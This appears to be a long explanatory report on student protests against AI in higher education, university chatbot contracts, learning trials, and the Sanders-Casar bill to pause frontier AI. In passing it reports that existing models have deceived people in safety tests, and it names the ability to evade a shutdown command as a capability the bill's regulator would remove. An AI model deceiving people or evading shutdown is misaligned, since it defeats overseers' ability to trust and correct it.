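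In *Artificial Education*, Harvard historian Jill Lepore (2026) criticized a Harvard dean, David Deming, for recommending that writing-intensive classes encourage students to use AI. She contrasted his advice with an August report from an MIT committee of faculty, students and staff, which warned that many uses of AI "deprive students of the opportunity to learn." The committee worried about AI's effect on problem sets, take-home exams, office hours and study groups. It also found that instructors were considering using AI for research tasks they would otherwise have hired undergraduates to do, which would mean those students lost both a first job and a chance to learn.

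The consent position is more about who decides how AI is adopted. When Dartmouth College signed an agreement with Anthropic, history professor Bethany Moreton complained that the college had struck it "beyond our ability to even know about it," according to The Dartmouth's *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Moreton was a claimant in a class action against Anthropic.

Consent could mean a personal right to opt out, a faculty vote, or student seats on the committee that chooses the product. An opt-out is the easiest to grant but probably the least useful, because a student who refuses to use a chatbot may still compete for grades with classmates who use one.

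The protesters are mostly closest to the consent position, since Irreplaceable also focused on who decides. The invitation to the MIT workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, referred to bringing AI "under public control" and deciding how people use it and whom it benefits. Matt Bach's speech in Boston leaned further toward keeping AI out of schools, but the national demand includes no classroom policy.

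### Northeastern's agreement with Anthropic

Northeastern is a clear example of adopting AI everywhere. In April 2025 it gave all students, faculty and staff on its 13 campuses free access to the premium version of Claude, which cost individual subscribers $20 a month (Northeastern Global News, *Perk of the Week*, 2025). It also agreed to design tools for higher education with Anthropic. Javed Aslam, Northeastern's chief of artificial intelligence, said the goal was to be "the world's leading AI-enabled university" (Northeastern Global News, *Northeastern and Anthropic to lead in responsible AI innovation in higher education*).

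Joseph Aoun, Northeastern's president, argues that colleges have to change because work is changing. "Instead of being on the defensive," he wrote in the February op-ed that Cooper described, colleges should "shake up the way universities prepare students for the world." In his June speech in London, he argued that the Industrial Revolution gave people powerful tools, but AI can act and make decisions on its own. Society therefore faces "a constant balancing act between AI agency and human agency," he said, according to Northeastern Global News.

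That is close to the September warnings about losing control, although Aoun draws a different conclusion from it. His argument about jobs is a good reason to teach AI somewhere in a degree, but a much weaker reason to use it in every course. A nursing student could learn in one class to catch a chatbot's mistakes about drug doses and still calculate doses by hand in another.

University leaders announced the agreement, but it is unclear whether they consulted students first or what Northeastern pays. Northeastern also provided access to Claude before it had a policy on using it. The student newspaper, The Huntington News, reported in *Northeastern AI policies under spotlight after viral New York Times article* that this policy was still "forthcoming," although the university had a general AI policy.

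The *New York Times* article described a complaint by Ella Stapleton, a Northeastern senior who had found signs of ChatGPT in a business professor's course materials and asked the university to refund more than $8,000 in tuition. The university refused. Her complaint shows why consent and disclosure can't apply only to students. A professor who forbids AI in essays but uses it to write lecture notes without telling students will have trouble persuading them that the rule is about learning.

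By 2026 Northeastern University was also encouraging its research administrators to use Claude. Its *University Supported Services* suggests Claude for reviewing proposals and summarizing guidelines, subject to the university's AI policy.

Harvard, one of the colleges organizers expected at the Boston rally, moved to Claude in the summer of 2026. Its Faculty of Arts and Sciences now offers the university version of ChatGPT only on request. Two days after the walkouts, The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Students Put Expanded Claude Access to Use in Classes, Personal Projects* (2026) quoted a first-year student, Sean Merrill, who preferred Claude only because Anthropic "didn't sign the deal with the Pentagon." Some students evidently judge AI companies on ethical grounds and still use their products.

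### What the Colorado universities bought

Colorado State University in Fort Collins built its own chatbot, CSU-GPT, with Microsoft and launched it in October 2025. The university's *AI @ CSU* describes it as a safe way for every student and employee to explore generative AI. Students use it through a university login, and Microsoft can't train its models on what they type. According to GovTech's *CSU Teams With Microsoft to Build Secure 'RamGPT' LLM*, the university paid $120,000 in 2025 and planned to pay $142,000 in each of the next two years. That is less than $5 a year for each of its more than 30,000 students.

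RamGPT, a second chatbot for students, was due in spring 2026, but The Collegian's *With RamGPT on hold, TILT events continue to promote AI integration* (2026) reported that budget limits and unfilled jobs had delayed it. The license fee is evidently only part of the cost, because a university also needs staff to run the system and teach others to use it.

University leaders seem to have made the decision to adopt CSU-GPT. President Amy Parsons called the speed of change "a reason to lead," and the university's technology chief, Brandon Bernier, acknowledged that some people on campus wanted to use AI for everything and others for nothing. It is unclear whether anyone asked students before the purchase. Hannah Parcells, a senior who edited the student newspaper and helped an English professor look for AI-written work, said afterward that encouraging a tool that "allows students to think less"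 was at odds with an educational institution. David Edwards, the director of web services, answered that people who oppose AI "don't need to use it."

Individual departments at Colorado State kept some control. Computer scientists began with a few classes, and professor Bruce Draper loaded textbooks and lecture notes into CSU-GPT so it could answer the questions students email at 2:30 in the morning. He planned to block requests for homework answers as far as possible. Genesea Carter, who helps run the composition program, asked the chatbot for an outline based on a class assignment and judged the result "C"-level work. Finding a definition in the course notes is useful in a way that outlining a student's essay isn't, even if the outline is good.

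The dispute at the University of Colorado was more public. The university signed a three-year contract with OpenAI for about $2 million to provide ChatGPT Edu on all four campuses. The *CU Independent* reported that the system office paid for the first year and left the campuses to fund the other two. Professors held a teach-in on AI in early March. Later that month, the university postponed student access from the end of March until at least August 14. KUNC's *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026) linked the delay to faculty concerns about the contract.

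Students also objected to the contract. It was one target of the March protest in Boulder, and the organizers planned to take their campaign to the university's governing board in April, Leading Fox reported. The rollout went ahead despite their objections, and CU Anschutz's *University OpenAI Initiative* lists degree-seeking students at CU Anschutz and CU Denver as eligible for ChatGPT Edu from August 2026.

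Still, the protesters and professors may have gained more than a few months. In CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026), the university promised to involve the campus in deciding "how, and whether," to keep the tool. The contract comes up for renewal every year, so the university could decide to stop. It would have been better to ask students and faculty before signing, but the annual renewal gives them a definite decision to argue about.

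### How Mines and Florida A&M are proceeding

Colorado School of Mines comes closest to leaving the choice to instructors. It has no single AI requirement, and its page for future students explains that each instructor will tell them when and how they can use AI, encouraging it for some assignments and forbidding it for others. Mines still wants every graduate to understand AI. It accepts that refusing to use AI can be an informed choice, but it doesn't accept refusing to understand it. More than 50 of its faculty have taken a course on redesigning assessments.

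Students had a clearer role at Colorado School of Mines than at the other universities. According to the school, faculty, staff, graduate students and undergraduates wrote its *Guidance for Using Generative AI in Teaching & Learning at Mines* together. Students therefore had a part in the text before it became policy, though a few undergraduates can't speak for everyone, and their involvement isn't the same as a student vote.

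Mines also seems to have bought less. Students can use Google's Gemini through their school email accounts, but a small trial of Microsoft Copilot is open only to employees, according to Colorado School of Mines' *Using Generative AI tools with your Mines account*. The Gemini access may have come with the school's existing Google accounts.

FAMU's leaders have embraced AI in general terms, but it is unclear whether the university has bought a campus-wide chatbot, what rules apply in its courses, or whether it asked students about either. New state rules don't settle these questions because FAMU is not one of the 28 state colleges they cover. It belongs to the separate State University System, which has its own governing board. In early September, *Florida proposing AI use requirement for 28 state public colleges* (Snelling, 2026) reported that the state might require those colleges to let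 students use AI. Less than two weeks later, WFSU's *Florida public schools and colleges are getting additional AI policies* (2026) reported that the Board of Education had approved rules for schools and state colleges.

Requiring instructors to allow AI would also be an odd way to promote learning. An instructor who wants students to write one essay without help has a good reason, and a state board cannot easily judge which essay that should be.

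### New York City's ban through eighth grade

On September 2, 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI through eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. The city's school system is the largest in the United States, and News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026) reported that the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the district's students. It covers the 2026–27 school year, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026).

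The ban has exceptions. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) describes a presentation by city officials in which the rules still allowed assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English, as well as coding assignments and robotics. High schoolers could make limited use of AI for subjects such as AI literacy and career readiness. Teachers could not use it for grading. The same rules limited laptops and tablets for younger children, which will make it hard to separate the effects of less AI and less screen time on test scores.

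Before the ban, some students wanted action on AI. At a protest, Syeda Sara, a 14-year-old ninth grader in Queens, said that AI "can be useful" but that some students were relying on tools "that do the thinking for them," ArcaMax reported. The ban stops at eighth grade, so it wouldn't have covered her.

A ban through eighth grade makes more sense than one at a college. Young children are still learning to read, write and do arithmetic, and they are worse than adults at judging when a tool is doing too much for them. But there is much less trial evidence for them than for teenagers and undergraduates, so the policy is mainly a precaution. It also can't stop a seventh grader from using a chatbot at home.

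### What happened when researchers tested chatbots

The best-known evidence for caution comes from a trial at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They randomly assigned whole classes, with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11, to one of three conditions for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced problems, and then everyone took an exam without books, laptops or AI.

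The groups differed only in what students could use during the practice period. One group had its usual books and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers if asked. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. The instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students often make.

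During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. GPT Tutor, the guided version, therefore prevented the harm but did not measurably improve learning, despite the higher practice scores.

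A trial at Harvard had a much better result. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class, also in the fall of 2023. In one week, half of the 194 undergraduates studied a topic at home with the tutor while the others learned it in class through group work and an instructor's feedback. The next week they swapped. Everyone took a short test before and after each lesson.

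The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutor, so the gain with AI was more than twice as large. Students also spent less time with the tutor, typically 49 minutes compared with an hour in class.

The tutor also used GPT-4, but the researchers gave it worked solutions, had it take students through a problem one step at a time and told it not to reveal the whole answer. The trial therefore provides little evidence about giving students an ordinary chatbot without those instructions. It also covered only two lessons at one of the most selective universities in the world. Students were tested soon afterward, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered by the final exam.

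The two trials' results conflict less than they appear to because the trials tested different stages of learning. Bastani and colleagues changed how students practiced after a teacher had explained the topic, while Kestin and colleagues changed how students first learned it. An AI tutor could therefore be good at explaining a new topic, such as surface tension, but poor at helping students with homework.

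Newer trials suggest similar conclusions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a quiz afterward without AI, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assistant didn't make programmers significantly faster either. Those who asked it to explain concepts did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, although this may be partly because they were more curious to begin with. Anthropic published the study even though it sells a coding assistant, which makes the findings somewhat more credible.

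Google and the British education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a version of Gemini adapted for teaching, with 165 secondary school students in 2025. Human tutors checked each message before it went out and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. Afterward, 66.2 percent of the students tutored by LearnLM solved a problem on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent of those tutored by a human alone. The gap is small and uncertain with so few students, and both companies wanted a good result. The trial also relied on constant human supervision, which few colleges would pay for.

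Broader reviews have been more negative about ordinary use. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, concluded in January 2026 that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. It drew on more than 400 studies and interviews in 50 countries. Many of those studies are weaker than the trials above, and the conclusion is about children, not college students.

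None of these trials tested the strongest models of late 2026. This matters most for the Turkish result, because GPT Base answered the problems correctly only about half the time. Current models rarely fail at high school mathematics, so they would mislead far fewer students. But a chatbot that is nearly always right is more tempting to copy from. Better models would probably raise practice scores further, but it's hard to say whether exam scores would rise too. The Harvard result seems more likely to carry over, since a stronger model should be at least as good at explaining physics in an equally well-designed lesson.

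### Why practice scores can rise while learning falls

A student's practice scores with a chatbot partly reflect the chatbot's help, so they can rise while the student's scores on exams taken alone fall. People learn a method partly by trying to recall it, choosing the wrong step and finding out why it was wrong, and a chatbot can let them skip that work.

Suppose two students can each solve four of ten algebra problems. Ana practices without AI. She tries all ten problems, gets five right, and struggles with the rest for half an hour. Ben asks a chatbot whenever he gets stuck and hands in eight correct answers, but he worked out only three of them himself. On the exam, Ana solves six problems and Ben solves five. Ben's practice score was 60 percent higher than Ana's, but his exam score was 17 percent lower. He still improved, but by less than he would have without the chatbot.

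Students may not notice when using AI leads them to learn less. In the Turkish trial, students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. An explanation can feel clear to a student who couldn't reproduce it ten minutes later. This is a problem for policies that rely on students to judge when AI is helping them, and for colleges that measure success with satisfaction surveys.

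A related problem is "cognitive surrender," or accepting an AI's answer without checking it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that they had secretly set up to get some right and others wrong. In one experiment, people with the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In September 2026, the phrase appeared in headlines about students, including The Star's. *MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender.'* (2026) reported that university leaders were "all over the map" about how to respond. The puzzle experiment measured decisions made in a few minutes, so it doesn't prove that a semester with a chatbot weakens anyone's reasoning.

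### Cheating and AI-text detectors

A student who submits a chatbot's essay gets credit for practice they skipped. Detectors look for statistical patterns that are more common in AI text than in human writing, and the best have become quite accurate. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several in 2025 on nearly 2,000 human passages and on AI versions of them. The strongest, a commercial product called Pangram, wrongly flagged about 1 percent or less of the human passages. An open-source detector wrongly flagged between 30 and 69 percent of them, depending on the kind of text. Another commercial detector, GPTZero, missed around half of the AI passages after a program had reworded them to sound human.

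These figures describe AI models from 2025, and accuracy on newer ones could be better or worse. Older results can make detectors look less accurate than they are now. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by people who had learned English as a second language. That is a good reason to test any detector on such students' work, but it isn't the error rate of the best detectors now.

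Even a good AI detector raises false alarms, as exam-monitoring software does. When Vanderbilt University switched off its Turnitin detector in 2023, it noted that a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 students had submitted the year before. Drafts, version histories and a short talk with the student about the paper's argument are better evidence of authorship than a flag.

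Students are more likely to be honest about using AI if admitting it is safe. Aaron Bauer, an instructional designer at Colorado State, recommends a form on which students explain how and why they used AI, with no punishment for those who are honest, according to The Collegian. This would work well for assignments that allow AI, but it can't replace unaided work when the aim is to find out what a student knows.

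### What a college could write into a policy now

The evidence supports neither a complete ban at a college nor giving everyone an unrestricted chatbot and encouraging its use in every course. The safest starting point is to decide what students should be able to do alone. Carapezza (2026), in *‘Cognitive surrender’*, wrote that AI is forcing colleges to reconsider what they want students to learn and how to measure it. In first-year calculus, students probably need to differentiate a function without help before they can tell whether software has done it correctly. In a fourth-year design course, the aim may be a working bridge model, and banning AI could make the course less like the job.

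Instructors know these aims best, so Mines is right to let them set the rules. The main drawback is that a student with five courses may face five different policies. A college could reduce confusion by requiring every syllabus to give each assignment one of a few standard labels, such as "no AI," "AI for feedback only" or "AI allowed with disclosure." Professors should also disclose their own use of AI.

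Some assessment has to happen without AI, and it has to count for a meaningful part of the grade. It could be a written exam in a classroom, a ten-minute oral exam or a problem solved at the whiteboard. These take staff time, which is hard to find for a class of 300, but a college that grades only take-home work can't tell whether students can do the work without AI. Students with disabilities may still need assistive technology in these exams, as New York City recognized.

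For homework in introductory courses, a tutor that gives hints is probably a better choice than an open chatbot. There is good evidence that it can avoid some of the harm from open chatbots, but the evidence on whether it improves learning is more mixed. Students can still open another chatbot in a new tab. Frequent short quizzes without AI would give them a reason not to, and would show them early if they had learned less than they thought.

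Asking students and faculty before signing a contract is also worthwhile, though the learning trials can't show whether it is. A campus vote won't improve a chatbot's teaching, but it could bring out objections while the college can still act on them, including objections to a company's conduct or AI's environmental impact, which exam scores don't measure. Refusing to use the product should not lower a student's grade unless using AI is part of what the course teaches.

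Most colleges have time to adopt AI carefully. When the Chronicle of Higher Education surveyed 93 college technology leaders in 2025, only 13 percent said they were moving "full speed ahead" with generative AI, according to GovTech. A college could start with a one-year contract for an AI tool and randomly assign some sections of a large course to use it for homework and others to go without. If the sections with AI did worse on the same final exam, taken without AI, the college would have a good reason not to renew the contract.

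## What a freeze would do, and how a protest might lead to one

A freeze on frontier AI in the United States would have to come from the federal government, though colleges can rewrite their course policies and states can restrict camera data. Before the students walked out, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill for a freeze on September 3 and released its text on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

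### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban and pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers building or deploying systems that outperform people in most cognitive tasks and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

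In an earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have banned systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That would have included an AI that did most office work about as well as a competent employee. The September 23 text would apparently ban such an AI only if it did better than people.

The pause covers "advanced" AI, which the bill's sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. An operation is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model by multiplying the number of adjustable numbers in the model by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion fragments of text would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and a model twice as large trained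 on the same text would be well over it.

This threshold would not affect the engineering student's image classifier or the hospital's X-ray tool, which a literal freeze on AI development would stop. But it would apply to more than the newest models, so a company could be years behind the leaders in late 2026 and still have to stop. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

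Counting operations also measures effort rather than ability. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so a 2028 model could fall below the threshold and still be more dangerous than a 2024 model above it. The bill partly addresses this with criteria based on what systems can do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Existing models have deceived people in safety tests, so a strict reading could cover products already on sale. Stan described self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for the regulator to watch for.

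### Who would enforce it, and when the pause would end

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the law, with advice from a board of experts. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as the ability to evade a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

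People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty," which presumably means the government would dissolve them or end their right to do business.

The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The bill goes further than a freeze on development, because a company could lose the right to sell a finished model.

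The conditions for ending the pause are clearer than anything on Irreplaceable's walkout page, but they give a lot of power to whoever controls the department's budget and appointments. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau took a year to open and three years to get a Senate-confirmed director. A similar delay would prolong the pause even if nobody thought it was still necessary. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that advanced AI has become safe.

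The bill had no number when Roll Call reported on it on September 23. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight, so he could have vetoed the bill even if it passed. If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

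The bill had supporters inside the industry. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thought the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach."

### Proposals to slow down without stopping

Some AI executives have proposed slowing development without a legal halt. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12. He had earlier said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to draft legislation from the Office of Sen. Sanders. The draft also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing. Both executives' support depends on what rivals do, whereas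 the Sanders-Casar pause would begin regardless of what China did.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more detailed proposal on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

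The proposal and the bill are both meant to keep people in control, but Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, while Altman and Brockman would allow it within limits. Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but under their plan a company that could show good safeguards would never have to stop.

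Any such agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. If a model always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. To calculate perplexity, one averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct words, then raises *e* to that average.

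Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that an outsider could check on text the developer hasn't seen, provided all companies use the same text and split it up the same way. It also tends to fall steadily as models get bigger, so a company could roughly predict when its models would reach a limit.

But perplexity can miss abilities that a model gains through reinforcement learning, in which it tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into a network without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

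Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than humans did. Because models passed people on this measure years ago, a limit based on perplexity would have to use an arbitrary number. Such a limit might still be useful alongside tests of specific dangerous abilities.

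Voluntary limits also depend on companies keeping their word when it becomes expensive. A letter from the Office of Sen. Sanders to AI companies quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause scaling whenever it outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures, and Meta's 2025 promise to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. Sanders accused the companies of betraying such commitments. They could answer that the conditions for stopping had not been met, but each company judged that for itself. Casar made the same complaint about voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry."

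Other members of Congress have proposed milder laws. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, would have a federal agency publish standards for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that the standards would be voluntary. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill would go further and let regulators limit access to a running model, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. It is closer to an emergency brake than a freeze, and could be useful for the models a freeze would leave running.

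### What a freeze would change for hiring

If a freeze had begun on October 20, employers could have kept using every model they already had. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen while employers were using those models and weaker ones. Many firms had barely started reorganizing work around them, so hiring could keep weakening for years without another advance in AI.

A freeze might even speed up adoption in some firms. A manager who has put off buying an AI system because a better one is due in three months would have less reason to wait. But some employers may be hiring fewer beginners now because they expect AI to do the work soon. A credible freeze could persuade them to hire more, particularly for jobs where today's models make too many mistakes. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

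The more important effect is probably on jobs that current models can't do. Suppose an accounting firm can use AI for a third of a trainee's tasks today and could use next year's model for two-thirds. A freeze would keep the share at a third, removing the firm's strongest reason to cut the trainee's job altogether. That would benefit a first-year student, but it would do little for someone who graduated in May and is still looking for work.

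That graduate would need other policies, such as subsidies for employers who train beginners, paid apprenticeships or a right to human review when software rejects an application. Better information would help too. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has a section on AI's effects on jobs, with required disclosures, Labor Department reports and additions to existing surveys. To capture what the students fear, such reports would have to cover hiring by age or experience, not just layoffs.

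### What it would change for cameras and classrooms

A freeze would change almost nothing about campus surveillance. Training an ordinary image-recognition model takes around 10^18 or 10^19 operations, at least a million times fewer than the Sanders-Casar threshold. Companies could keep developing license plate readers during the freeze, and campus police could keep buying them. A freeze might delay better systems for searching hours of video by description, although smaller models can already do some of that.

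The useful rules would be about data. A legislature could require every police department to follow the limits on storing, sharing and searching data that a careful college might set for itself. It could also require police to get a warrant before tracking someone's past movements. At FAMU, ending the agreement with ICE would do more for a student afraid of a traffic stop than any limit on OpenAI would.

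A freeze would help education somewhat more. Students would still have chatbots that can write their essays, but teachers would no longer have to redesign assignments for a new model every few months. Researchers would also benefit. The best trials of AI in teaching tested GPT-4 in 2023 and were published in 2025, when students were already using better models. With a two-year freeze, a university could test the chatbot its students use, publish the results and act on them before the product changed.

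This would be worthwhile only if somebody paid for the trials and colleges took them seriously. A college could also get some of the same stability without a freeze by signing a contract that keeps one version of an AI tutor in place for a school year.

So the freeze is a poor remedy for most of the students' complaints, but it fits the September warnings much better. For students who mainly worry about superintelligence, it is a fairly direct response. Students who worry about surveillance would be better off backing a privacy bill, and those who worry about jobs have reason to want both a freeze and some help with hiring.

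### Whether China would go ahead

The usual argument against a freeze is that American companies would stop while Chinese ones carried on. Trump put it simply when he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He also claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot."

Sanders answers by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan was deeply hostile to communism but still negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors would also use export controls, which can keep advanced chips from foreign developers.

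How good this answer is depends on what each government wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has much reason to trust a promise to stop. But if both governments believe that racing is likely to end with nobody in control, each would prefer to stop if the other did, and would race only out of fear that the other was racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The statements by Amodei and Hassabis fit this kind of game, in which inspections can make an agreement stable.

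The reply is weaker for the first months of the Sanders-Casar pause, which would start before any agreement existed. Roll Call reported that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause for that reason. If Trump is right about the size of the American lead, a short pause would use up part of it and leave time to negotiate, but a pause that lasted several years because the department had trouble hiring could use up all of it. I think the bill would be easier to defend if it made a longer pause depend on progress with China.

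There was some interest in such a deal. Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards," and AI safety was due to be a central subject of Trump's talks with Xi Jinping at the White House that week. On the day the bill came out, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

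### Whether anyone could verify it

An agreement depends on each side's ability to catch cheating. Frontier training is somewhat easier to inspect because it needs large numbers of specialized chips, which come from a few manufacturers, and buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could track chip sales, compare them with satellite images and power records, and visit the largest sites. Chips could also log how much computing they do, though a government would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the logs.

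How hard it would be to hide a training run depends heavily on the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 operations in about a month, and a thousand would take a little under ten months. A thousand such chips use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so they would be easy to hide in an ordinary industrial building. Newer chips would do it faster. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 H100s for ten months and would be much harder to conceal.

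A freeze with a threshold of 10^25 therefore couldn't be verified with much confidence, at least in a country that didn't cooperate, though a freeze on the very largest runs probably could be. Cheating below that level would still matter, but a cheater would have trouble getting far ahead of everyone else. Verification will get harder if developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips.

Stopping data center construction is easier to check than stopping a training run. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed this earlier in 2026, in a bill to halt new and upgraded AI data centers until Congress passed safety legislation. The bill relied heavily on the argument about jobs, quoting Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things." Halting construction is less targeted than limiting training, because it would limit the growth of computing for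 every use, including running existing chatbots.

### What people would lose, and the charge of Luddism

A freeze would have drawbacks. OpenAI says that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, and stronger models would presumably do more of both. When the bill came out in September, Casar stressed that many AI systems could continue as before and looked forward to "medical breakthroughs" from them, Roll Call reported. The bill would spare many scientific models, such as those that predict protein shapes, because they take far less computing than the threshold. But general-purpose frontier models are increasingly useful in research, and patients waiting for a treatment would be worse off if it arrived two years later.

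Whether a freeze would save more lives than it lost depends on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AI from the next two years of development would prevent 5 percent of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, and that a freeze would delay this by two years. About 6 million more people would die because of the delay. If the freeze also lowered the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, given a population of 8 billion. But if researchers wasted the two years and the risk stayed at 10 percent, the 6 million deaths would bring no benefit. The choice is much closer for someone who puts the original risk at only 0.1 percent. A freeze that removed this risk completely would save 8 million lives in expectation, which is still more than the delay would lose. But if it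 removed less than three-quarters of the risk, it would save fewer than 6 million and do more harm than good.

The quality of the plan for the pause therefore matters about as much as the size of the risk. The Sanders-Casar bill would use the pause to set up a regulator. It would be stronger if it also funded a large safety research program.

The last objection is that the protesters are Luddites. Northeastern Global News' *Every technological revolution has its Luddites. AI is no different* (2026) reported that the *Wall Street Journal* had declared 2026 a "Hot Luddite Summer." The technology investor David Friedberg uses "Luddite" as an insult, while a group of young New Yorkers calls itself the Luddite Club.

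The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811. Many of them had worked with machines for years. They objected to manufacturers who used machines and untrained workers to make cheap goods at lower pay, and Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death. Living standards eventually rose a great deal, but that did little to help the skilled workers who had lost their trade. Comparing the protesters to Luddites is therefore less of an insult than people suppose. The comparison also doesn't fit Irreplaceable very well, since the group looks forward to some uses of AI. And it doesn't answer the warnings about losing control of AI, because textile machines carried no risk of taking over a government.

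### Irreplaceable's route to binding rules

Irreplaceable's plan runs through 2029 and doesn't rely on a one-day walkout to pass a law. The group wants to build its base in 2026, then bring together unions, parents, faith leaders and consumer, child safety and climate organizations in 2027 to agree on a federal agenda. In 2028 it wants every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown." It says members of Congress who side with the AI companies in 2029 should expect "hundreds of angry people at every town hall."

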